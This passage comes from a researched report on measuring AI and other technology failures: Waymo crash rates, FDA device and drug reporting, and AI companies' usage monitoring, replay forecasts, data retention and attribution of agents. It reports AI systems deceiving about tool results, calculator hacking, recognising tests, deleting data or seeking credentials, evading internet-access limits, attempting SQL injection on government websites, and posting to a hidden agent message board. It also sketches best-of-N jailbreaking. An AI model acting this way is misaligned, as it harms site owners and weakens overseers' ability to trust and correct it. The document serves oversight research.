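Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has driven too few miles. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271 million miles. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes two fatal crashes involving Waymo cars during this period. One was a collision of at least six vehicles in San Francisco. In the other, a motorcyclist in Arizona hit a Waymo and was thrown into the road. The Waymo did not appear to be at fault in either crash, but a fair comparison has to count both because human death rates also include crashes in which the driver was not at fault.

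If these were the only two deaths, the 95% interval for Waymo's true death rate would run from less than 0.1 to about 2.4 times the human rate. Kalra and Paddock's target of 275 million miles assumed no deaths. With two deaths, a fleet needs about 580 million miles to show that its rate is no higher than the human rate. The comparison is also rough because the human rate is a national figure that includes freeways and rural roads.

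Waymo pools the miles from all versions of its software because splitting them would leave too few for each version. The pooled figures could hide a bad update for some time. If an update doubled the rate of injury crashes, overseers would need about 35 million miles on each version to detect the change, based on the formula for comparing two rates. That is around two months of driving at Waymo's pace in early 2026. Detecting a doubling of serious-injury crashes would take about 2 billion miles on each version, or ten years at that pace. Waymo relies on tests and a written safety argument to approve each release, and uses the crash record to check that process afterwards.

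New kinds of road cause a similar problem. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets because its cars have driven few freeway miles. In May 2026 the company paused its freeway service to fix how the cars handle construction sites, according to Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. Hundreds of millions of miles on city streets are little help in estimating that risk, or the risk of driving in snow, which rarely falls in the cities in the comparison.

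Waymo's comparison of its cars with human drivers leaves out any crash in which nothing touches the Waymo, because police records do not count untouched vehicles either. The rule treats both sides alike, but it would miss a danger that driverless cars create more often than people do. In October 2025, a Waymo that was not cleared for freeways took a wrong route onto one near San Francisco and stopped in a traffic lane. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* recounts that an SUV driver trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. The comparison excludes this crash, but Waymo reported it to NHTSA, so an overseer looking for defects can still find it in the federal reports.

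Outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for companies other than Waymo, because operators must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes its driverless miles. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) therefore had to estimate the total mileage for all companies. It estimated that Waymo had driven about 170 million miles by December 2025, then divided that figure by Waymo's share of the market. It used two estimates of that share, 49% and 68%, which imply totals of about 350 million and 250 million miles.

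In May 2026, NHTSA declined to require companies to report mileage or near misses. It said its reporting order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies, and that it can ask for mileage when it investigates. This may be enough for detecting defects, but it leaves the public dependent on what each company chooses to publish for counting failures.

The number of crash reports can change for reasons unrelated to safety. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that makers of driver-assistance systems in private cars may never learn of a crash, so a company whose cars transmit more data may report more crashes only because it knows about more of them. The Los Angeles Times reports that Waymo's rate fell from about 57 crashes per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. During that period, NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many minor collisions,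 so part of the fall may be due to the rule change rather than better driving.

### Medical AI has reports but no mileage

In the United States, manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions involving medical devices. The reports go into an FDA database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found 943 MAUDE reports from 2010 to 2023 for 823 AI devices, just over one per device on average.

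Two product categories account for 594 of the reports, or 63%. One contains a system that identifies microbes in patient samples, and the other a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app. (Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of reports, but in their table the four largest categories make up only 82%.) The two products may have more users, or their makers may report more diligently. MAUDE has no data on how often people use a device, so these counts do not show that the products are unsafe.

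The reports also lack basic details. None gives the location of the event, 32% omit its date, and 73% do not indicate whether a health professional made the report. Only two reports concern a death, and both indicate that the device was not to blame.

The reporting categories cause a deeper problem. The FDA built the system for hardware such as hip implants, and whoever files a report must classify the event as a malfunction, an injury or a death. But an AI device can do harm while working exactly as its maker designed it. It may have learned from patients unlike those it now sees, or its patients may change over time. It may do well on average but badly for one ethnic group or a rare disease, or give very different results for similar patients. Babic and colleagues argue that the usual idea of a malfunction fits none of these failures. Most of them appear only when someone compares results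 across many patients.

A lack of reports is therefore weak evidence of safety. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covered 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Only 52 had any report in MAUDE. Manufacturers had recalled 43 devices, and about half of these (22) had no report in MAUDE and no safety notice in a database covering 18 European countries. Reports did carry some information, since half of the 16 devices that appeared in both databases had been recalled.

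### When treatment hides whether a prediction was right

Better forms would not solve every problem, because doctors act on a medical AI's predictions and so change the outcomes that are recorded. Suppose a hospital uses AI to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The system flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop sepsis without treatment. Doctors give all 100 antibiotics and prevent 30 of the cases. The records then show sepsis in only 10 of the 100 patients, so 90 of the warnings look like false alarms when only 60 were.

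A poor system could leave the same records. Perhaps only 10 of the 100 patients were going to develop sepsis, and the antibiotics helped none of them. Data on a million more patients would not help distinguish the two cases, because the records don't include what would have happened without the warning. Retraining the model on these records could make it worse, by leading it to rate patients like the 30 whom doctors saved as low risk.

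Hospitals can avoid this problem by running the system silently before they use it, so its predictions don't affect care. They can also withhold some warnings at random, though this raises ethical problems, or check predictions against evidence that treatment can't change, such as a sample taken beforehand. All of these methods require planning. *From Bench to Bedside* describes draft guidance from 2025 in which the FDA asks makers of AI devices to have a plan for monitoring performance after release.

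### Two lessons from drug safety

Drug regulators have relied on voluntary reports of adverse reactions for decades. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies that compared the number of reported reactions with an estimate of how many had occurred. In the median study, 94% had gone unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. At 94%, each report represents about 17 reactions. Across the middle half of the studies, that number ranges from about 6 to 50, so overseers can't multiply the reports by a standard factor to get the true total. *A multi-center cross-sectional study of Chinese Herbal Medicine-Drug adverse reactions* explains that reactions can go unreported because patients don't mention them, or because doctors don't ask about them or recognise them.

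The FDA's Sentinel System analyses health insurance claims for more than 100 million people instead of relying on volunteers to report problems. The claims show who received a drug and who later went to hospital, so they include the total number of people given the drug, which voluntary reports lack.

Before the FDA can order a company to run a new safety study of an approved drug, US law also requires it to find that existing reports and Sentinel's analysis system will not be sufficient. Reviewers apply this test to one safety question at a time, considering whether the data identify the right patients, the use of the drug, the harm in question and other possible causes, and whether Sentinel's methods can analyse them. *Broadening the reach of the FDA Sentinel system* lists common reasons why the claims data fall short, including too little clinical detail to identify the harm and missing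 information about other causes. A hospital stay produces a claim, for example, but a mild symptom may not, so the same 100 million records can be enough to answer one question about a drug but not another.

Sentinel can also collect evidence about a drug for years. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Pharmacovigilance for Neuropsychiatric Therapies* cites a study of 222 new treatments that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Of these, 71 later had a withdrawal, a boxed warning or another safety alert, at a median of 4.2 years after approval. Evidence about a drug accumulates because the drug stays chemically the same, whereas AI developers often replace a language model within months.

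### What general-purpose AI could borrow

Companies that run chatbots and agents could easily produce an equivalent of Waymo's mileage figures, because they can count conversations and completed tasks automatically. A government could also require reports of specific events, such as an agent deleting a customer's files or paying the wrong person, much as NHTSA requires reports of airbag deployments.

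Data on outcomes are harder to obtain. A car crash leaves damage and usually witnesses, but bad medical advice from a chatbot does its harm after the conversation has ended, and the user may never connect the harm to the advice. Chatbots are more like diagnostic devices than cars in this way, and counting conversations more carefully will not show how many users were harmed.

Overseers often lack a human benchmark as well. Police have recorded crashes for decades, but nobody keeps a comparable record of how often office assistants delete the wrong file or how often friends give dangerous advice. Overseers could still track whether one version of a model fails more often than the last, if they count failures the same way each time.

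The FDA's sufficiency test would be the easiest feature to copy because it requires no new data. An AI regulator could name the failure it is worried about and check whether it can identify the affected users, the outcome and other possible causes from a company's logs. If not, it would have grounds to order a separate study.

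## What can AI companies measure from their own usage records?

A company that runs a chatbot can easily count conversations, but finding failures among them is harder. Users send millions of messages a day, far more than any staff could read, and many messages contain private or commercially sensitive information. Developers now have language models read the transcripts instead and publish some of the resulting statistics.

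### From conversations to statistics

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic studies the use of its models without having analysts read conversations. The system, also called Clio, starts with a random sample of conversations. It records simple facts about each one, such as the number of messages, and a model writes a short answer to a question the analysts chose, such as what the user wanted done. The model is instructed to leave out private details.

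Clio then converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. An algorithm called k-means groups similar embeddings together. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts, because a description of a small group could identify someone. A model writes a title and summary for each remaining group, and a final automated check removes groups whose summaries still contain private information. If several hundred people asked for help with a disputed printer invoice, an analyst might see a group called "Resolve billing disputes" and its size, but none of the invoices.

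The researchers tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew. It recovered the right categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, they found no private information in the final groups. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so large samples are fairly cheap to analyze.

Grouping conversations can expose problems that nobody thought to look for. Using Clio, Anthropic's staff found and then banned a network of automated accounts that used the free version of Claude to write spam for search engines. Coordinated misuse of this kind can be invisible in any single conversation.

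Clio removes small groups, which makes it less useful for finding rare problems. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of Clio's privacy protections, gives 50 conversations as an example of the minimum group size. In a sample of a million, that minimum would hide any pattern that occurs in fewer than one in 20,000 conversations, unless it fell within a larger group. To count a problem they already know about, developers can skip the grouping and have a model grade every conversation in the sample. People usually label a smaller set of those conversations by hand so that the developer can compare the model's grades with theirs.

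The first Clio results came from a million conversations on the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai. Anthropic left out business customers and everyone who used its models through the API. It later included API traffic in its study of agent autonomy. In that study, it estimated that a person was involved in 73% of tool calls and that 0.8% of calls were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Both figures are based on a model's judgements of the records, and people may be involved more often than estimated because the records don't include later reviews.

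### How often do specific problems occur?

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the model's safety report, gives the rate of deception, which OpenAI defines as misrepresenting the model's reasoning or actions in an answer. OpenAI used a monitor to check the chain of thought in a large set of conversations representative of real use. The monitor flagged about 4.8% of responses from the older o3 model and 2.1% from a near-final version of GPT-5 Thinking.

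On a separate set of deceptive and honest conversations, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct, and it caught 84% of the deceptive responses. If these figures held in real use, false alarms and missed cases would nearly cancel out, and the true rate for GPT-5 Thinking would be about 2.0%. But the share of flags that are correct falls when deception is rarer, and OpenAI did not report how common deception was in the test set. The comparison between the two models is more reliable than either rate if the monitor makes similar mistakes on both.

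The overall rate also mixes serious and trivial cases. GPT-5 Thinking did worse than o3 in one category because it more often failed to cite sources when instructed to, but in many of those cases it had no relevant source to cite.

Tests designed to provoke deception gave much higher rates. When OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about images, o3 gave deceptive answers 87% of the time.

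*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines how often conversations with Claude could leave users with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that don't reflect their own values. The study used 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe".

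The most common severe problem was what the researchers call reality distortion potential, such as when the model confirms a user's delusion about a government plot. It occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,100 in the sample. In 0.048% of conversations (with a narrow 95% confidence interval of 0.045–0.052%), the user showed signs of having actually adopted a distorted belief, for example by acting on it.

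This interval accounts only for sampling error, and errors in the ratings could easily be larger. Over 95% of Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of the human rater's. But a "severe" rating for a conversation the human rated "moderate" would count as within one level and still inflate the severe rate. The screening step also missed slightly more than 10% of the conversations with a moderate or severe problem or risk factor, which lowers the estimates. Sharma and colleagues could only examine each conversation in isolation, and users who regret following the model's advice may never return to mention it. They therefore think their figures for actual harm are probably a lower bound.

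The rate varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for one of these problems, compared with under 1% of those about software, which made up around 40% of use. If more programmers started using Claude, the overall rate would fall even if the rate for each topic stayed the same.

User feedback would have been a poor way to find this problem. Sharma and colleagues found, in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, that those with moderate or severe potential for it received a thumbs-up more often than average.

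OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Sharma and colleagues cite over 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people.

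These estimates are much less certain than the deception rate. OpenAI warned that they "may change materially" as its methods improve, and explained that catching a useful share of such rare conversations means accepting some false alarms. The announcement includes neither confidence intervals nor the detector's accuracy. OpenAI reported possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.01% of messages, so a false-positive rate of one in 10,000 would be enough to produce the whole figure.

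OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists to review more than 1,800 model responses. The reviewers judged whether the model had responded well, not whether the user was in distress, and they agreed with each other 71–77% of the time. Their disagreements limit how precisely anyone can measure the rate of bad responses, however many conversations a company examines.

| Problem | Estimated rate | Counted per | Published check on the classifier |
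|---|---|---|---|
| Deception by GPT-5 Thinking | 2.1% | Response | 81% of flags correct, 84% of cases caught, on a separate test set |
| Severe reality distortion potential (Claude) | 0.076% | Conversation | Over 95% of ratings within one level of a human's |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent (ChatGPT) | 0.15% | Weekly user | None given with the estimate |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania (ChatGPT) | 0.07% | Weekly user | None given with the estimate |

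Ranking these problems by their rates would be a mistake, because the rates have different denominators and measure different things. The rate of possible psychosis or mania, for example, is seven times as high per weekly user as per message. The deception and reality distortion rates describe what a model did, while the ChatGPT rates describe the state of its users, whom the model may have helped.

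Companies can measure changes more reliably than absolute rates. In early trials of GPT-5's main chat model on real traffic, OpenAI compared random samples of its responses with those of GPT-4o. Sycophancy, or excessive flattery and agreement, was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI also had a model with web access check the facts in answers to typical ChatGPT requests. GPT-5 Thinking gave 78% fewer answers with a major error than o3. Human reviewers agreed with the checker on 75% of claims. When OpenAI's staff examined the disagreements, they found that the checker tended to catch more real errors than the humans.

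### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Developers can also use past conversations to forecast how a new model will behave. Williams and colleagues take a real conversation with an existing model, cut it off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. Automated graders check these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the same graders check a sample of real replies, so anyone with both sets of results can see how accurate the forecast was. Williams and colleagues badly underestimated calculator hacking with this method but were more successful with other behaviours.

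The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers excluded temporary chats, employees, Enterprise customers, API traffic, the coding product Codex and conversations with attached files. In the results for GPT-5.4, the quality of the forecasts varied widely.

| Behaviour (cases per 100,000 responses) | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
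|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about what a tool did or found | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

A developer with the forecasts in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) would have known before release that lying about tools would triple. It would also have expected calculator hacking to become rarer, but that tripled too. Across all the models studied, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, and the worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

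When a behaviour's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction right 84% of the time. For banned content, Williams and colleagues could compare the forecasts with OpenAI's usual tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts. The forecasts got the direction right for 12 of 13 such changes, and the usual tests did so for 7.

OpenAI would have done about as well overall with a much simpler method, which is to assume that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. The replay forecasts were closer than this assumption for 11 of the 20 behaviours, and their average score was no better. They were closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed substantially. Developers most need to know about those behaviours, but nobody can tell before release which ones they will be.

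To make the test fair, the team publicly registered their forecasts and scoring rules in March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. They revised the forecasts in April, before looking at the results but after the release, so the final versions were not true advance predictions. They later found and corrected a copying error that had made their method look better than it was.

Replayed conversations are harder for a model to recognize as tests than conventional tests are. When asked to judge whether conversations were tests, GPT-5.2 labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of conventional tests. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would therefore be unlikely to adjust its behavior in a replay.

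Williams and colleagues found that an automated search of replayed conversations would have revealed calculator hacking before it first appeared in GPT-5.1. Calculator hacking was fairly common and was the only new kind of misalignment they knew of in the period, so this is limited evidence that the method would find other kinds. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

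Rates also change while a model is in use. For the typical behaviour, Williams and colleagues found that rates varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than from one model to the next. OpenAI's changes to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this variation. A rate measured in one week may be out of date a month later, and the researchers suggest using the most recent conversations for forecasts.

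OpenAI now uses this method routinely. For GPT-5.5, it replayed recent GPT-5.4 conversations and included the estimated rates in its safety report. Outsiders can do something similar with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. When Williams and colleagues tried this, their estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's private data. Using WildChat, they correctly identified the better of two models 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. OpenAI notes that people who volunteered their chats may have avoided sensitive topics, and that AI use has changed since the chats were collected.

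### Agents inside the company

OpenAI reports its most complete monitoring coverage for the agents its own staff use. IT Brief UK reported that less than 0.1% of the company's internal coding traffic went unmonitored, mainly in custom or local set-ups. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes extending monitoring to all internal use of that model with tools, including training runs and evaluations. OpenAI also began monitoring all outside customers' use of Astra with tools.

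Coverage here means that a program has checked the record. Staff see only the records it flags. OpenAI also supplies both figures used to calculate coverage, the monitored traffic and the total traffic, so an agent running on a machine the company did not know about would be missing from both.

OpenAI compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, by replaying 54,218 past coding tasks from records of its internal work with both models. Another language model simulated the tools' responses, because an unreleased model acting on live systems could cause the damage that the test was meant to predict. Astra's replies received 34 flags for severe misbehaviour, and Sol's received 73. Severe misbehaviour means actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Because these counts are small, the true reduction could be anywhere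 from about 30% to 70%, even allowing only for chance. Flags for searching for login credentials were more common with Astra.

The replays of agent tasks were less convincing than those of chats. A judge model mistook the simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. Astra's chain of thought showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replayed tasks and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original records, which came from several models. Astra still had an advantage in the tasks where neither model showed this awareness. OpenAI treats the result mainly as evidence about internal use, because outside customers give the model different work.

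### Who decides what to measure?

Large developers already have enough conversations to measure behaviours that occur at least a few times in 100,000 responses. In a sample of 700,000, a behaviour that occurs 300 times per 100,000 would appear about 2,100 times, which is enough to estimate its rate to within about 4%. At 4 per 100,000, there would be 28 cases and a margin of nearly 40%, which is still enough to detect a large change. For common problems, collecting more conversations would improve the estimates only a little. Hand-labelled examples from real use would help more, because the main uncertainty is whether the classifier is right.

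But this argument is about what companies could measure, and they also choose which questions to study, how to define each problem and which results to publish. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that developers face competitive pressure to keep usage data private even when publishing it would be in the public interest. Outsiders can't know how many rates a company has measured but never released.

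Changing definitions make it harder to follow a problem over time. OpenAI increased the number of misalignment categories it tracks in coding work from 6 to 11 for the Astra report, and it warned that its future figures on mental distress might not be comparable with earlier ones. Even if there are good reasons for each revision, an outsider who sees a rate fall from one report to the next can't be sure that the behaviour became rarer.

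Companies sometimes publish results that reflect badly on them. Sharma and colleagues, who drew mostly on data from Anthropic's own product, reported that potentially disempowering conversations seemed to become more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. They could not tell whether Claude had changed or whether different users had started giving feedback. Williams and colleagues reported that their method failed to beat the simplest alternative. These examples don't show how many such results remain unpublished.

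Registering forecasts in advance, as Williams and colleagues did, reduces a company's discretion. Once the company has fixed the categories, graders and scoring rules, it can't quietly drop a behaviour because the result was embarrassing. It still chooses the behaviours at the start, and a regulator that wanted a different list would have to ask for one. Outsiders would need access to the conversations to confirm that the graders work, and few have it.

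## What do the records leave out?

A company's analysts can study only the conversations that the company keeps and that they have permission to examine. Anthropic's first Clio results left out business customers, and OpenAI's replay study left out Enterprise and API traffic. Developers keep no lasting record of some business traffic, and people who run a model on their own computers may send them nothing.

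Missing records matter mainly when the missing use differs from the recorded use, and overseers rarely have grounds to assume the two are alike. Suppose a developer can review 80% of its traffic and finds 10 failures per 100,000 responses. If the other 20% fails five times as often, the overall rate is 18 per 100,000, nearly double the measured rate.

### Business traffic that developers do not keep

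Some business customers have an arrangement called zero data retention. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes it as a promise to eligible API customers that the company will not keep their prompts or the model's responses after processing a request.

The arrangement has exceptions. Some of OpenAI's API features may still store data, and OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which it must report by law. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, so its analysts can count the flags, but they can't reread the conversations to find out which flags were false alarms, and when a failure is rare, nearly all of them could be.

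Zero retention also makes some attacks hard to detect. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets past the safeguards. If each variation has an independent 1% chance of success, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 300 will succeed. A system that checks each request and then discards it cannot connect the 300 attempts.

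Anthropic gave this reason in June 2026 when it began to require 30 days of retention for its most capable models, even from customers with zero-retention agreements. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* says the company deletes the data after 30 days unless a safety investigation or the law requires keeping it longer. Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models on these terms, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. In September the company gave eligible customers zero retention on two of the models, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, until it could offer a replacement.

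The replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, entered public beta in November. Customers still keep 30 days of prompts and responses, but can store them in their own cloud storage. Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, explains that Anthropic software run by the cloud provider periodically scans the stored data for signs of sophisticated attacks. If it finds any, both the customer and Anthropic receive an alert, but Anthropic can't open the related records. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026), the case file sent to the customer's security team contains no prompts or responses, so the team has to look them up in its own storage.

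OpenAI has developed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, which sends the company a limited signal indicating the type of suspicious activity. Business Standard's *AI firms sharpen privacy pitch as enterprises demand control over data* adds that customers can investigate in their own systems and choose whether to share what they find.

Both systems preserve the evidence, but it is spread across many places. A bank can investigate its own alert thoroughly. Anthropic can count alerts across all its customers but relies on them to learn how many were real. The scans target serious misuse and agents that exceed their instructions, so an ordinary mistake, such as ordering the wrong toner, would probably not trigger an alert.

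Anthropic does not say what share of its traffic runs without retention. It developed the new system with more than 100 customers, and its discussions included a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators class as globally important. The missing traffic therefore probably includes much work in finance, healthcare and law, where mistakes can be serious. Failure rates from consumer chats are a poor substitute for records of that work.

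Companies may delete the content of chats and files long before they delete other records of use. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, business customers can retrieve an Activity Feed that goes back six years, but chats and files last only as long as the customer's own policy allows. An investigator might find that an employee used the system on a certain day but not what the employee asked.

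### Open-weight models and private computers

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so anyone can download and run a copy. The developer receives no logs from those copies unless whoever runs them chooses to send some.

Someone may hold usage records even when a model's weights are open. Stein and colleagues point out that many people use open-weight models through a cloud company, which receives and processes the usage data much as OpenAI does for its own models. Records are harder to get when a model runs on a privately owned computer. If thousands of individuals and small firms each host their own copy, a regulator would have to collect records from all of them, and many may have kept none.

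The amount of unrecorded AI use is very hard to measure. Download counts don't help much, because one downloaded model may serve a million users and another may sit unused on a laptop. Cloud hosts and online marketplaces can count the traffic that passes through them, but any share of use calculated from their figures leaves out private computers, which overseers know least about.

People who use unrecorded models are unlikely to be a random sample of users. Someone who plans to commit fraud has a reason to choose a model that nobody monitors. At the workshops behind the NIST study, one attendee warned that people can fine-tune (further train) models to produce child sexual abuse material and that many organisations don't monitor for this. Rao and colleagues also quote the remark that open-weight models are "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". A developer that discovers a dangerous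 flaw can withdraw a hosted model the same day, but it can't recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

Businesses that run their own models may have more complete records than those that rent them. A hospital with an open-weight model on its own servers can log every prompt, response and correction, and its compliance officer can read them without outside permission. The model's developer has none of these records.

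Employers can also miss AI use that a developer has recorded. Rao and colleagues describe staff who have an approved AI tool at work but ask some questions through a personal account. The developer of the service they use there may have the whole conversation, while the employer does not know it took place.

### One task, several partial records

The software firm, the model's host, the supplier and the bank each held part of the record in the earlier example of the purchasing agent. The record can be split further, because the company that develops a model does not always host it. Mistral, a French company, developed Mistral Large, and Microsoft hosted it on its own servers. In such an arrangement, the host handles the requests, so the developer may know little about how people use its model.

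Companies can't always solve this by sharing their logs. Rao and colleagues cite work by Pratt and Tanjaya on two legal obstacles. Logs may contain personal data that a company can't share without consent, and the company may have promised its business customers confidentiality. Another obstacle is technical. When many agents work at once on different machines, communication delays make it impossible to record all their states at the same instant, so investigators may struggle to establish which agent acted first.

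The evidence of an incident can be widely scattered, as it was in June 2026. On 17 June, AI agents made more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website, according to *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers from the AI evaluation lab Transluce and other organisations. The agents seem to have been looking up school statistics. They sent their requests through Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that can fetch and save any page on demand.

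At one point an agent tried and failed to get past a site's filters with a simple SQL injection, which adds database commands to a web address. In the 40 seconds before that, the agents had entered a series of odd values, such as -1 and 999, where the site expected the number of a US state.

At least three organisations would have held part of the record:

- The agents' operator could have had the task, the reasoning and the tool calls.
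- The archive had the addresses requested, the times and the pages that came back.
- The department had its own server logs and could check its databases for damage, but the requests probably looked like visits from a Portuguese archive.

From the archive's public copies, Cable and colleagues could reconstruct the order of the requests to the second, but they could not establish the purpose of the odd values without the agents' reasoning. The archive's records also could not show whether the attempt had affected the department's website or databases. The department established that it had not.

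These agents were probably in training or testing rather than working for a customer. If a customer had set the task through another company's application, there would have been two more sets of records to find.

Each organisation also has its own rules for deletion. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts that agents left on an obscure German-language wiki while working on a web research task. The wiki saved every edit longer than 64 characters, and another site the agents used saved only edits longer than 100, but nobody chose those limits with investigations of AI in mind. A few deleted pages are now unrecoverable.

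Records can also be deleted before an incident is reported. On 25 September, 100 days after the attempted attack, Cable and colleagues told the Department of Education about it. If the only detailed record had been a log kept for 30 days, it would have been deleted 70 days before that report.

### Whose agent was it?

A website operator who notices strange traffic may not be able to tell whether an AI agent sent it, let alone whose agent it was. The researchers had several clues in the Department of Education case. More than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag that began with "oai", and 99.6% of those were for combinations of data that matched one question in Google's DeepSearchQA, a public test of web research. The question was about school counsellors and race-related bullying in four states.

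The tag suggests a link to OpenAI but does not prove it, because anyone can add three letters to a web address. Education Week's *OpenAI's Models Probed Websites of Department of Education, Other Agencies* (2026) reports that Transluce said the agents appeared to come from OpenAI, and that OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings.

Other cases had weaker clues. In May and June, unidentified agents sent 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada for divorce records from 1905 to 1911, and 13 of the requests contained attempted attacks. The tactics and dates were close to those of agents that the researchers had already linked to OpenAI, but Cable and colleagues did not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI.

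In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) examined agents that used a web security service to get around limits on their internet access. They used shared targets, tactics and timing to link two of three attempted hacks directly to a group of agents that OpenAI had confirmed as its own. They could not directly link the third, an attempt on the University of New Mexico's digital library. They also could not rule out successful attacks, because the service allows private scans that do not appear in its public records.

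Identifying an agent from its tactics will probably become less reliable as more companies run similar agents. Two developers may train their models on the same public test questions, and the models may then discover the same tricks. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* includes two cases from October 2026 labelled "Model and operator unknown". In one, an agent seems to have split a program across 42 web addresses to analyse a jazz recording.

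Agent identifiers would reduce the guesswork in attribution. Stein and colleagues want each agent to give an identifier showing that it is an agent and which developer is accountable for it. A more secure version, which Rao and colleagues attribute to South and colleagues, builds on OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets a user give an app limited access to an account without sharing the password. The agent would have its own credentials, which a website could check before granting access and an investigator could later trace to whoever was responsible.

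According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), government guidance from 2026 recommends temporary credentials for sensitive actions and continuing checks on agents' identities. It also recommends comparing agents' reports with system logs, which could expose an agent that misreports or conceals what it did.

Credentials work best where a website requires them. The Department of Education's statistics were public, so the agents didn't need to log in. A request that passes through an archive may also arrive without any identifier the agent attached, and someone who runs an open-weight model can leave the identifier out. Users who want to avoid detection can also easily remove hidden marks from AI-written text.

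Identifiers also put users' privacy at risk. Rao and colleagues cite a warning from Chan and colleagues that even if an identifier contains nothing about the user, the times and details of an agent's actions could reveal who that user is. For example, an agent that books a flight between two small towns on a particular morning may have only one possible user.

### What would be missing from a complete log?

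Even a complete log of every message, tool call and line of reasoning from every company involved would not show what the user intended. A recruiter and a fraudster might ask for a list of a company's finance staff in exactly the same words. Rao and colleagues list intention among the things usage monitoring cannot reveal, and note that Anthropic's Clio cannot determine it. A published misuse rate therefore measures how often a classifier flags requests as misuse. It includes some requests from novelists and security researchers, and it misses criminals whose requests look ordinary.

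Logs often don't show who the user is. One workshop attendee wanted to know whether a system's users were children, doctors or people caring for the elderly, because this "changes the stakes". The same answer about a drug dose could be a useful reminder for a nurse but dangerous for a twelve-year-old.

Companies could survey their users, but the people who answer are not typical. Attendees told NIST that most people ignore automatic surveys or answer them only when they are unhappy. Suppose 5% of 10,000 users are dissatisfied, and 10% of those respond, compared with 1% of the rest. The company receives 50 complaints and 95 favourable answers, so 34% of users appear dissatisfied.

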